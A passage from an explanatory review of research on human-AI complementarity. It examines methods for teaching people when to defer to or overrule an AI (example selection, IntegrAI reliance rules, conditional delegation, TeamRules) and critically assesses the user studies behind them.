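The football example has no value at this stage, because the person already defers on football. The widest region would reduce expected errors the most. It prevents 5.6 errors on flowers and chemistry and adds 0.6 on the two football questions, where the person's chance of a right answer would fall from 100% to 70%. But at α = 1 the algorithm has to reject this region, because only eight of its ten questions share the same right decision. It chooses the flower region instead, then adds chemistry at the next step.

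Wide regions cover more cases with fewer examples, but people may not be able to tell what the cases in a wide region have in common, and the advice is wrong for some of them. The researchers introduced the constraint partly so that people can understand why they should follow the advice.

### What the method guarantees

Picking the best example at each step need not produce the best set, since two examples that look unremarkable alone could work well together. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag prove a limit on how much this can cost. If *D_m* is the set the algorithm has chosen after *m* steps, *D\** is the best set, and L(∅) is the loss without teaching, then at α = 1

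L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(D*) + (1/e) · L(∅)

Since *e* is about 2.718, the weights are about 0.63 and 0.37. Suppose an untaught team would make 100 errors on the data and the best possible examples would reduce that to 40. The algorithm's examples would then leave at most 0.63 × 40 + 0.37 × 100, or about 62 errors. This means the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. Adding an example must never raise the loss, and an example must never reduce the loss more when added later than when added earlier. Both conditions hold when regions have no exceptions, because every example that applies to a case then recommends the right decision and their vote is always correct. A new example can therefore help only on cases where the prior habit was wrong and no earlier example applied, and the number of such cases can only fall as examples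 are added.

The argument fails for regions with exceptions, as the invented questions show. The football example was worth nothing at the start. If the algorithm has instead chosen the wide flower region, two football questions get bad advice. The football example is more similar to those questions than the flower example is, so adding it now would override the flower example there and prevent 0.6 errors. Its value has gone up, so the guarantee no longer applies, though the algorithm may still do well on such regions.

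Singla and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of examples that brings a learner's error below a given level is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They showed that a fast method for this problem would also quickly solve set cover, the problem of finding the fewest groups that together include everybody. Each wrong rule the learner might hold corresponds to a person, and each example corresponds to the group of rules it contradicts. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag proved that a generalization of their selection problem is also NP-hard.

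The theorem applies to a learner who follows the model exactly, including by using the regions the algorithm intended. It compares the chosen examples with the best ones for that learner, and doesn't show how well real people will learn from either.

### Simulated learners

The researchers first tested their algorithm on simulated people who learn as the model assumes. They grouped reading questions into 15 clusters and gave the AI and the simulated person separate random error rates for each cluster. They compared the team's accuracy with that of an oracle, which always gives a question to whichever has the lower error rate for that cluster.

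When all regions had to be free of exceptions, the algorithm did much better than the alternatives, including random examples, LIME's selection, examples spread evenly over the data, and examples chosen to help the learner predict the AI's errors. The last comparison is the most interesting because it separates teaching people where the AI fails from teaching them where they should defer. The gap narrowed when the algorithm could use regions with exceptions.

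A second simulation measured how much team accuracy is lost when examples are chosen without knowing the learner. The simulated person was more accurate than the AI but deferred too often. The figures show how many percentage points the team's accuracy was below the oracle's after 30 teaching examples.

| Condition | Gap to the oracle |
|---|---|
| Algorithm has full information | 6.4 |
| Prior habit unknown | 6.9 |
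| Person learns regions of the wrong size | 9.7 |
| Person's errors unknown | 13.5 |
| Both unknown, and regions of the wrong size | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Teaching helps almost as much when developers don't know the person's habit, but much less when they don't know where the person errs. In that case, the improvement over no teaching falls from about 10 points to about 3. This agrees with the argument that a list of the AI's weaknesses is not enough to tell people when to overrule it. Rough estimates of the person's error rates are good enough, though. In a related test, they could be off by up to 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss of benefit.

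The researchers also simulated an expert who identifies six of ten kinds of image perfectly and guesses on the other four. The AI was a real image classifier, and the expert initially ignored it whenever its confidence was below 50%. Four teaching examples raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. This simulated expert is close to the easiest kind to teach, because the boundary between what they know and don't know is so sharp.

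These learners are all built to follow the model, so the simulations test the choice of examples but not whether people learn this way. Another approach starts from mistakes that people are known to make. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses records of earlier participants predicting how a simulated taxi or skateboarder would move. When one wrong prediction accounted for most of the errors on a test, the researchers showed it to new learners as an example of a mistake. This method requires data from earlier learners, but it doesn't require a theory of how they arrived at their mistakes.

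### From an example to a lesson

For their study with real people, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag used questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which the reader has to combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question in their illustration asks which of two genera of plants is native to more continents. The teaching has four steps:

1. The person answers the question or presses a button to let the AI answer.
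2. The person sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. The person sees a description of the region around the question. It consists of ten typical words, such as "shrubs" and "flowering", and two further questions. One lies near the edge of the region but inside it, and the other lies just outside, where the opposite decision is right.
4. The person writes down a lesson about when to use the AI.

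The AI fails on the plant question and on the question inside the region, about the chemical formula of a substance in citrus fruit. It succeeds on the question outside the region, about an aquifer in Nebraska. The lesson in the illustration is that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography.

Like the pair of numbers on either side of the threshold in machine teaching, the two contrasting questions are meant to show people where the region ends, which a single example can't do. Writing the lesson makes people commit to a generalization, and education research suggests that feedback and efforts to retain a lesson both help learning. The interface kept the lessons on screen during the test, so nobody had to remember them.

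### The study with crowdworkers

The researchers simulated an AI because the leading model they first examined for these questions had only a few small regions of error. They divided the questions into 11 topics using the embeddings of their paragraphs and, for each topic, chose at random whether the AI would get all the questions right or all of them wrong. To give people a reason to want the AI's help, they deleted one supporting sentence from each passage, so that some questions were impossible to work out.

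The researchers assigned 50 crowdworkers to each of three groups. The taught group worked through nine teaching examples in the four steps. The LIME group saw 18 examples chosen by LIME's selection method, with the important words highlighted. This group answered nine of them, received feedback and wrote lessons, then only viewed the other nine. It did not get the typical words or the contrasting questions. The third group received no teaching.

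Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback, seven from topics where the AI was right and eight from topics where it was wrong. The two taught groups could let the AI answer but could not see its answer first. The researchers hid the answers so that these groups would rely on what they had learned about the AI, without further clues. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding.

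The score was F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| | Taught | Untaught, AI's answer visible | LIME examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| Answers left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| People's own answers | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% | 45.4% |

Overall, taught participants did no better than untaught ones. The taught group's own answers were about 10 points better than those of either other group, but the answers it left to the AI were about 7 points worse than those the untaught group left to the AI. All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that teaching helped people know when *not* to defer but not when to defer.

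The AI alone scored 46.7, so all three groups beat it. The researchers did not measure how well people do without the AI, so we can't tell whether any group achieved complementarity. All three did if people working alone would have scored 50, but none did if they would have scored 60.

The comparison with the untaught group is hard to interpret because that group saw the AI's answer and the taught group did not. Seeing the answer is an advantage, since a reader can check it against the passage. The equal scores could mean that teaching made up for not seeing the answer, or that neither teaching nor seeing the answer did much. A group with no teaching and no visible answer would have settled this, and a group with both would have been closest to how people use an AI in practice.

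Being able to see the AI's answer may also explain why the untaught group's deferred answers were better. Those participants could work out an answer, see that the AI's answer matched, and press the button to avoid marking the answer in the text. Matching answers are probably right, so these easy cases would raise the score for deferred answers even if participants had no skill in judging the AI.

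### Whether people learned when to defer

The simulated AI was either entirely right or entirely wrong on each question, so its score of 46.7 means it got seven of the 15 questions right. For the same reason, the score on deferred answers is the share of those questions where deferring was correct. Someone who deferred at random would average 46.7, and the taught group's 50.7 is within the margin of error of that average.

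We can also estimate from the scores how often each group deferred. The taught group deferred on about 60% of the questions the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong, compared with about 61% and 39% for the untaught group and 47% and 44% for the LIME group. Someone who used the topics perfectly would defer on 100% and 0%. The taught group distinguished slightly better between the AI's strong and weak topics than the LIME group, but it still deferred on about half of the questions in the weak topics, all of which the AI got wrong.

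This makes it doubtful that the taught group's better answers came from knowing the AI's weaknesses. The AI would have got wrong a somewhat smaller share of the questions they kept for themselves than of those the untaught group kept. They may have kept the questions they found easy and handed the hard ones to the AI. People can do that without learning where this AI fails, though it is a reasonable way to use an AI of unknown quality and could fit the researchers' phrase about knowing when not to defer.

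Topics without a teaching example probably weakened the effect too. There were nine examples for 11 topics, so at least two topics had no example of their own. Under the model of the learner, people fall back on their prior habit for questions outside the regions they have learned, so the average over all test questions may understate what they learned about the taught topics.

The lessons people wrote show their mental models more directly. The researchers had built the AI, so they knew that a correct lesson would name a topic the AI was good or bad at. They judged the lessons without seeing the test scores. In the taught group, 25 of the 50 participants wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 described the type of question or made the topic too broad or too narrow, such as writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote incomprehensible lessons.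 In the LIME group, 14 of 50 wrote accurate lessons, a significantly smaller share.

This is the study's best evidence for the method, because participants were randomly assigned to the different kinds of teaching. It does not show that the selection algorithm caused the difference, because the taught group also saw contrasting questions and a list of typical words, and was told to use both. A list that includes "shrubs", "plants" and "flowering" nearly reveals the topic. LIME's examples might have worked as well with the same help, so a fair test of the selection would give that help to both groups. The experiment also could not test the algorithm's main strength, which is accounting for the person's own errors. Those errors affect the right decision only when the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on a type of question, and this simulated AI was either always right or always wrong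 on each type. The researchers ran the selection without any information about people's errors.

Participants who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. The researchers take this as a sign that people perform better when they draw the right lessons, and knowing the AI's weak topics should help. But participants were not randomly assigned to write accurate lessons, so some of the difference may come from how carefully they read. Careful readers are more likely to see what several passages have in common and to answer questions about passages correctly.

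The detailed results fit this second explanation quite well. Almost all of the difference came from questions people answered themselves, on which those with accurate lessons scored 73.9 and the others scored 60.6. When they deferred to the AI, they scored 53.4 and 50.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Those with accurate lessons also took less time, about 32 seconds per question compared with 41. In the LIME group, people with accurate lessons again did much better on questions they answered themselves, scoring 70.0 compared with 53.7, but no better when they deferred. If accurate lessons had mainly improved people's use of the AI, the deferred answers should have improved too. We can infer from the figures that even people with accurate lessons deferred on about 47% of the questions the AI got wrong, so many of them did not follow their own lessons.

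A reading test before the teaching would have helped to separate skill from learning. Team scores mix a person's knowledge of the AI with their ability at the task, so it would also have helped to ask users to predict the AI's errors instead, as Stringham and colleagues later proposed.

The simulated AI's errors were in some ways easy to learn. They followed topics exactly, nine examples could represent most of the topics, and participants could see the lessons throughout the test. Even so, half of the participants did not arrive at an accurate lesson. The researchers had first considered using a real model whose errors fell into a few small regions. Lessons about that model would have been harder to find and would have applied less often. In the later traffic-light study, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, generated the descriptions automatically because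 half of the participants had failed to form accurate lessons themselves.

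## Learning reliance rules in plain language

A reliance rule is written advice to use or ignore the AI's answer in a particular kind of case. Mozannar and colleagues give "Ignore AI when it's a highway during the night" as an example. Their method, IntegrAI, learns such rules by first searching the data for regions where people would do better if they changed how they use the AI. A language model then describes each region.

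### The data behind a rule

For each case, IntegrAI needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives without the AI, and a record of whether people with no training relied on the AI. As in slice discovery, the cases should not come from the AI's training data.

For the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people judge images alone and then with the detector's help. Pressing a button marked "Use AI Answer" counted as relying on the detector. The researchers now had people's own answers and their reliance decisions for 400 images, but they wanted to search about 7,000. They trained one model on the 400 images to predict people's answers and another to predict when people would rely on the detector, then used the predictions to label the whole set. The search can't account for human weaknesses that the 400 images don't reveal.

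As in the 2021 teaching method, the best decision on each case depends on whether the person or the AI has the lower loss, but in IntegrAI the best decision is to ignore the AI when the losses are equal.

### What a region would gain

IntegrAI measures the gain from a region *N* against people's existing habits:

G(N) = the sum of ℓ(t_i, y_i) − ℓ(t′_i, y_i) over all cases i in N

where *y_i* is the correct answer, *t_i* is the team's answer under existing habits, and *t′_i* is its answer if people follow the advice. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the gain is the number of errors the advice prevents minus the number it causes.

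Suppose, with invented figures, that people currently rely on the detector for 40 of 100 images of highways at night. Advice to ignore the detector would affect only those 40. On 12 of them, the detector is wrong and the person would be right, and on 5 the detector is right and the person would be wrong. On the remaining 23, both would be right or both wrong. The advice would therefore add 7 correct answers overall.

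### The shape of a region

IntegrAI represents each case by a list of numbers *z*, which consists of its embedding followed by the AI's answer. A case belongs to a region if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

Here *c* is the center of the region and γ is its radius. The symbol ∘ means that each difference between *z* and *c* is multiplied by its own weight from the list *w*, and the bars denote the length of the result. A difference with a weight near zero has little effect on that length. If some of the numbers reflected the time of day and others the weather, a region could cover night scenes in all weathers by giving the weather numbers low weights. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, but the weights still allow more shapes than the Spotlight, which weights all the numbers equally.

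Because *z* includes the AI's answer, a region can cover only images where the detector reported no light.

Mozannar and colleagues require each region to contain between a fraction β_l and a fraction β_u of the cases. At least a fraction α of the cases in the region must have the same best decision, and the region's gain must be at least δ, which was two errors in their tests.

The second limit can exclude good rules. When the person and the AI are both right or both wrong, the best decision is defined as "ignore". At α = 0.8, a rule to use the AI would therefore need people to be wrong and the AI right on at least 80% of the cases. One rule that Mozannar and colleagues later taught was to rely on GPT-3.5 for exam questions about marketing, where its accuracy was 92% and people's was 40%. This useful rule could not meet a limit of 0.8, because people are wrong on only 60% of those questions.

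### Searching with gradients

A computer can't try every possible center, radius and set of weights. Gradient methods avoid this by repeatedly adjusting all the numbers in whichever direction improves the result, but they need small adjustments to have small effects. A case is either inside a region or outside it, so moving the center slightly usually carries no case across the border. The gain then stays the same, which gives the method no direction in which to adjust.

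IntegrAI solves this by giving each case a degree of membership:

m_i = σ(20 · (γ − ‖w ∘ (z_i − c)‖)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A case exactly on the border has a membership of 0.5. Membership is 0.88 at 0.1 inside the border and 0.12 at 0.1 outside it. At 0.3, it is almost exactly 1 inside and 0 outside. Any movement of the border now changes the total a little.

The limits on size and agreement become penalties, and the optimizer maximizes

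J = Σ m_i g_i − λ · max(Σ m_i − β_u n, 0) − λ · max(β_l n − Σ m_i, 0) − λ · max(α Σ m_i − Σ m_i s_i, 0)

Here, *g_i* is the gain from the advice on case *i*, *n* is the number of cases, and *s_i* is 1 if the advice matches the best decision and 0 if not. Each penalty is zero when the region respects the limit, and λ controls how heavily violations are penalized. The last penalty follows the rule Mozannar and colleagues state in words, because their printed formula would penalize agreement.

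Searches like this often settle on a region that is better than its close neighbors but far from the best. To reduce this risk, IntegrAI tries 20 starting centers for 200 steps each, then continues from the most promising one for another 2,000 steps. It runs this whole procedure separately for "use" and "ignore", because gradient descent can't optimize a choice between two discrete options, and keeps the better result.

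IntegrAI adds the winning region to the set if its gain is large enough, then recalculates the gains assuming people now follow the rules found so far. A second region in the same place would add little, so the search tends to move elsewhere. People follow the majority of the rules when a case falls in several regions, and keep to their existing habit when it falls in none.

Unlike the greedy method from 2021, IntegrAI gives every region an equal vote and can center a region anywhere, not just on an actual case. The earlier method's guarantee doesn't apply here because IntegrAI's regions can have exceptions and its search doesn't check every candidate.

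### Putting a region into words

A region may contain thousands of cases, too many to hand to the language model that Mozannar and colleagues used, and a summary of the cases inside may fit just as many outside. IntegrAI's second stage deals with both problems in five steps:

1. Obtain a short text for each case. For images, this can be a caption.
2. Give the language model the texts of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside. Ask for one short sentence that describes the first group and sets it apart from the second.
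3. Embed that sentence in the same space as the cases.
4. Find the outside case most similar to the sentence and the inside case least similar to it.
5. Add these two counterexamples to the lists, ask for a new sentence, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of images showing highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It omitted the lack of cars, because captions mention cars only when they are present.

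The search for counterexamples then returned one example from outside the region, a city street at night with many cars, and one from inside it, a highway on a clear night. With these added, the model described a clear highway at night and contrasted it with busy city streets. After one more round, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night" in various weather conditions.

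The final version is much closer, but a driver could still read "uncongested" as including a highway with a few cars. The procedure can't detect this misreading because it uses the distance between embeddings to measure whether a case fits the description. It also doesn't check whether the person or the AI does better on all the cases that fit the finished sentence, even though users will apply the sentence without access to the region behind it. IntegrAI does avoid the problem that Johnson and colleagues described, because its regions include the cases the AI gets right.

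### Tests on existing data

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the region search without users. They had each method, including k-means (ordinary clustering), find ten regions, gave every region the better of the two pieces of advice, and calculated how often a team that followed the advice would be wrong on new cases.

| Method | Traffic lights in road images | Exam questions | Sentiment of short texts | People in everyday photographs |
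|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Domino | 18.9% | 48.1% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| K-means | 19.0% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Greedy method (2021) | 18.9% | 46.1% | 20.0% | 23.8% |

IntegrAI had a clear advantage only on the road images. K-means matched it on the exam questions, Domino nearly matched it on the photographs, and all four methods were within the margin of error of each other on sentiment.

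The tests used a simulated person on three of the four datasets. This person was right on a random 80% of the road images, 70% of the photographs and 50% of the exam questions. Only the sentiment task used real annotators' answers. A coin toss decided whether the person relied on the AI before learning any rules. Because the simulated person's errors were random, they weren't concentrated in particular kinds of cases, so those three datasets tested only how well each method separates the AI's strong cases from its weak ones. The tests therefore provide little evidence on whether it helps to account for people's own errors and habits. The researchers also switched off the agreement limit for these tests.

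The improvement on road images is also small compared with what is possible. Someone who always ignored the detector would be wrong on 20% of the images, and the ten rules led to about 2 fewer errors per 100 images than that. The detector is wrong on roughly 22% of the images. If a person knew which ones, relied on the detector for the rest, and still erred on a fifth of the images it got wrong, they would be wrong on about 4% overall.

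In a second test, the researchers planted the regions themselves. They used labels such as the time of day to create some groups where a simulated AI or person was 95% accurate and others where accuracy was 60%, with 75% accuracy everywhere else. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well each method's regions matched the planted ones. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on photographs and 0.02 on road images. Domino scored 0.11, 0.04 and 0.05. Neither came close to recovering the planted regions, though IntegrAI did better than the other methods on a second measure.

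In the third test, the researchers grouped all the photographs containing each of 73 objects and compared IntegrAI's description of each group with the object's name. The average similarity was 65 out of 100 when the language model was given only photographs from inside the group. It rose to 67 with outside examples and 68 after ten rounds of counterexamples. These differences are smaller than the margin of error, though outside examples also improved results on other measures. For photographs of apples, the description changed from "fruit" to "apple". SEAL, an earlier method in which a language model describes clusters of errors, scored 44.

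Naming an object may be too easy a test to show what the counterexamples add, since none of these groups depended on something being absent. The scores are also unreliable for longer descriptions. For example, SEAL described one group of night highways without cars as "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions". This scored higher than IntegrAI's description on standard caption metrics, even though only IntegrAI's mentioned the light traffic.

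### The rules it found

The real rules were less clear than the highway example. One of the ten descriptions IntegrAI produced for the traffic-light study was "various scenes of city streets and highways" with varying weather, traffic and signs, which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several others covered daytime streets with vehicles, pedestrians and signs in different weather. The most specific was mainly about highways on clear nights. A driver with only the descriptions could hardly tell which rule applied, so anyone who learned from these rules must have relied mostly on the images that came with them.

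The descriptions were much better for exam questions. A user who reads "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience" knows exactly when the rule applies, although one region still mixed algebra, biology, public relations and statistics. The search had a large advantage on this task because it could use the name of each question's subject.

The descriptions are vague because the method chooses regions before describing them. The first stage looks for gain and relies on the embedding space to make its regions describable. If no short phrase fits a region, the second stage still has to describe it, because the method can't go back and search for another. Mozannar and colleagues suggest finding and describing regions together, so that the search keeps only those that people can recognize. Stringham and colleagues also think better discovery is needed before users can learn the errors of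 language models this way.

### Rules that people write themselves

People can also write the rules. Volunteer moderators on Reddit already do something similar with AutoModerator, a tool that can report every comment containing a word on their list. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) combined such lists with a model that detects toxic comments. The combined system reports a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model judges it toxic.

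The combination makes some surprising words useful. "You" was one of the best words for comments on Wikipedia, because the model is good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary mention. Without the model, a rule to report every comment containing "you" would work very badly.

Lai and colleagues tested whether people could find words like this by looking at what the model does. They recruited 240 crowdworkers and kept 234 for the analysis. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the model had trained on, and half with comments from Reddit, where it was much less accurate. Even among its most confident predictions on Reddit, 42% of the comments it reported were harmless.

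Each worker searched for words, read comments that contained them and chose at least ten words as rules. Each used one of four versions of the tool. The first imitated AutoModerator and had no model. The second showed the model's prediction for each comment, the third also highlighted the words behind the prediction, and the fourth added a list of the 15 words that the model used most often. Nobody saw the correct labels. Workers earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

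The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. On both sites, the rules workers wrote with the model had higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, they also did better than the rules of workers who had no model. On Reddit, adding the model gave no advantage over plain word lists. The version with the model's top 15 words did significantly worse than plain lists when the researchers applied each worker's rules as a set.

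A common swear word was a reliable sign of toxicity on Wikipedia but much less so on Reddit, where people also use it in harmless comments. Between 55% and 59% of the Reddit workers who saw the model's predictions chose it as a rule, but it was not among the ten most popular choices of workers who had no model. The model's frequent use of the word seems to have misled workers into thinking it was a good rule, though they could have noticed the problem by reading the comments more carefully.

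Higher precision than the model alone is also a limited success. These rules can only cancel the model's reports, so they never catch a toxic comment that the model misses, and they let through every toxic comment that contains no listed word. Lai and colleagues accept this because volunteer moderators can't deal with everything and care more about avoiding false alarms. Moderators who had tried an earlier version of the model on their own forum asked the researchers to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments. The same trade-off could be a bad one in medicine, where a missed case may be the worse mistake.

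Unlike IntegrAI, people needed no records of unaided answers or past reliance, and they produced their rules in about ten minutes. Keywords are easy to understand, and a program can apply them without mistakes. But people only test the words they think of, and a road image has no keywords to search for. IntegrAI can find regions in any data with a suitable embedding, though the borders of those regions are hard to describe in words.

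### Who applies the rule

Unlike a moderator's keyword, which works even if the moderator forgets it, a rule about night highways requires the driver to remember it and notice when it applies. Some newer systems have a machine detect when a rule applies, even if the rule is in ordinary language. *IntentLint* (2026), a tool for people who analyze data with an AI, proposes rules in plain language and uses a language model to check when an accepted rule applies. Users accepted 86 of the 157 proposed rules. The language model's judgment of when a rule applied agreed well with people's on average, with a score of 0.86, but only 0.64 for the worst rule. These rules guard against conflicts in an analysis and don't describe an AI's failure regions, but a rule learned by IntegrAI could use the same kind of check.

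*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents TeamRules, a method that removes the need to teach the user anything. The person decides first, and the AI then offers advice only where it is likely to do more good than harm. The method learns when to offer advice from the person's past decisions, their confidence in those decisions, and how readily they accept advice that contradicts them. It produces one set of rules for recommending "yes" and another for recommending "no".

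Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the AI is right in 80% of such disagreements. If the doctor accepts its advice half the time, 100 disagreements produce 40 corrections and 10 new errors, a net gain of 30 right answers. If the doctor accepts only one time in ten, the net gain is 6, but the doctor still spends time on all 100, so the advice may not be worth the interruption. Wolczynski and colleagues include this time in what the method optimizes, so it can select a less accurate model that helps where a particular doctor is weak. IntegrAI's rules for the road images, by contrast, were the same for everybody.

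The evidence for TeamRules comes from simulations of people taking advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, reports that TeamRules beat other rule-based methods on three real datasets and two artificial ones, even when its estimates of how people respond to advice were imperfect. Real users might respond differently once they notice that the AI sometimes gives no advice, for example by taking its silence as agreement.

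In learning to defer, the machine decides which cases to hand to a person, so the user no longer has that choice. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that the person then usually makes only a small fraction of the decisions. Mozannar and colleagues say such a method would be the natural choice if only accuracy mattered. They limited their own method to a few describable regions so that people could understand the advice and make every decision themselves.

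These approaches can improve on an AI's accuracy only to the extent that people are right where it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that this happened on only 8.9% of items. The AI alone was right on 68.9%, so even a perfect choice between its answer and the person's would have reached only 77.8%. Choosing by the AI's confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a larger possible gain on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, where a perfect choice between the AI and a committee of people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. However, the methods tested for making that choice did not consistently improve accuracy.

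## Teaching rules before the work or showing them during it

A developer can teach IntegrAI's rules to users in lessons before the work starts, or have the software show each rule beside the cases it applies to. Showing rules during the work spares users from having to remember them, but gives them more to read before each decision. Mozannar and colleagues tried both methods on blurred traffic lights and on exam questions.

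### Lessons and recommendations

Each lesson covers one region and has three steps:

1. The user judges a random case from the region, chosen so that the region's advice is right for it. The AI's answer is visible, and the user can accept it by pressing a button.
2. The user finds out whether their own answer was right and whether the AI's was.
3. The user learns that the case belongs to a larger group. The screen shows the advice for that group, its description, how accurate the AI and people are on it, and a gallery of other cases from it.

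After the last lesson, users repeat the ones they got wrong. The lessons give users the description, which participants in the 2021 study had to work out for themselves, and two accuracy figures that show why the advice makes sense.

To make a recommendation, the software checks whether a case and the AI's answer fall inside a learned region. If they do, it shows the region's advice and description next to the AI's answer. The check uses the region's exact borders, which should be a large advantage for road images because their region descriptions were so vague.

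The instructions warned participants that a recommendation was "not always correct". On an example screen from the exam task, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a gap between the teeth is a physical trait a child might inherit, but the recommendation is to ignore the AI because it is often wrong on "various questions on different topics".

### The card that every group read

All participants first read a summary that the researchers call a human-AI card. It describes the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and training objective, and gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people. It also lists the AI's accuracy on categories of cases where that accuracy differs from its average. For traffic lights, these categories included the number of lights in the image, images without cars (83%), images with few pedestrians (76%), and images in daytime or overcast weather (75%). The researchers listed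 a category if its difference from the average had a p-value of 0.05 or less. They did not correct for the many categories they checked, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The card for the exam questions gave GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, from 86% in psychology and sociology down to 42% on global facts.

The trials therefore measure what lessons or recommendations add for people who already have a list of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Lessons and recommendations had less to add on the exam questions, because most of the rules, like the list, were about subjects. Anyone who had read the list already knew, for example, that the AI was good at marketing.

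### The traffic-light trial

Mozannar and colleagues recruited four groups of 50 crowdworkers. The first group judged 20 images alone and 20 with the detector's recommendations, in random order. The second did the same after lessons on IntegrAI's ten regions. The third took shorter lessons based on regions Domino found, and the fourth received recommendations but no lessons. The table gives averages with their standard errors, and reliance is the share of images on which people pressed the "Use AI Answer" button.

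| Condition | Accuracy | Reliance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% ± 0.7 | | |
| Person alone | 78.5% ± 1.7 | | 5.4 |
| Together, card only | 77.2% ± 1.4 | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Lessons | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% ± 1.4 | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Recommendations alone | 81.4% ± 1.8 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| Domino lessons | 80.4% ± 1.4 | 24.4% | 6.8 |

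The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, or about one more right answer in every 20 images. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the standard errors are compatible with a gain of about 1.5 to 9 points.

People who had taken the lessons scored 82.6%, which was also better than the detector alone and people alone. This would be complementarity, but the researchers did not test either difference. Judging by the standard errors, the advantage over the detector is probably real, and the advantage over people alone is a little less certain.

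In the trial, people working alone were about as accurate as the detector, though the card had led them to expect an average of 72%, six points below the detector's. This may be partly because the researchers inserted three unblurred images for every 20 as attention checks and counted those answers in the scores. People who got all of those right and 72% of the others would score about 76%.

### Comparing the lessons with the alternatives

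Lessons without recommendations were the only kind of help that significantly improved on the card alone. This does not by itself show that lessons work better than recommendations, or that IntegrAI's regions work better than Domino's, though the researchers come close to claiming the latter. Because the Domino lessons brought no significant gain, they argue that IntegrAI's lessons did more than make people familiar with the task, and that insights from its regions may explain the rest of the gain.

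This reasoning is a common statistical mistake, which Gelman and Stern (2006) describe in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) illustrates it with two groups that change by the same amount on average, but the change is significant only in the group whose results vary less. To show that two effects differ, researchers have to compare them directly.

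In the traffic-light trial, recommendations alone brought a gain of 4.2 points, but accuracy varied more in that group. The lessons did only 1.2 points better than recommendations alone, with a standard error of about 2.2, and 2.2 points better than the Domino lessons, with a standard error of about 1.9. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. If the lessons really are 2.2 points better than Domino's, a trial would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

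Even a clear advantage over the Domino lessons would not show that IntegrAI finds better regions. The Domino lessons stopped after the second step, so participants practiced on images and got feedback but never saw a description, advice or a gallery.

That practice may account for much of the benefit. The Domino group scored 3.2 points higher than people with the card alone, more than half the gain from the full lessons, though this difference could be chance. People who judge a series of blurred images and learn the right answers may get better at spotting traffic lights, and the group with only the card had no such practice with the detector. A better control group would have practiced on the same number of random images, with feedback but without rules.

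The size of the gain also suggests that it did not come from the rules alone. In the earlier tests on existing data, a simulated person who was right on 80% of road images reached about 82% by following ten rules perfectly. Participants started lower and reached 82.6%, even though they had to apply the rules from memory. The rules may help real people more, since their errors are less random than the simulated person's, but practice and luck probably also contributed.

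### Reliance and time

The reliance figures understate how often people used the detector. Participants were told to press the button only if the AI had helped them and they wanted its answer. If they agreed with the AI but had worked out the answer without it, they were to choose "yes" or "no" themselves. Someone who looked again because of a box on the image, saw the light and chose "yes" could reasonably not press the button.

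Lessons raised reliance from 16.5% to 25.5%. The researchers do not report how often people pressed the button when the detector was right versus wrong, so it is unclear whether reliance became more appropriate.

After the trial, participants explained how they decided when to use the AI, and the researchers had GPT-4 summarize the differences. Both groups tended to use the detector when an image was unclear. Those who had taken lessons were more likely to mention the type of road or the presence of cars, which at least suggests they remembered something from the regions. The researchers call this analysis informal.

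People who had taken lessons and also saw recommendations pressed the button on 66.5% of images. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the detector's own 79.0%, as expected given that they took its answer most of the time. Recommendations had no such effect on people who had not taken lessons, who pressed the button on only 21.4% of images. People may follow advice more readily after seeing its accuracy figures, though the exam trial does not support this explanation.

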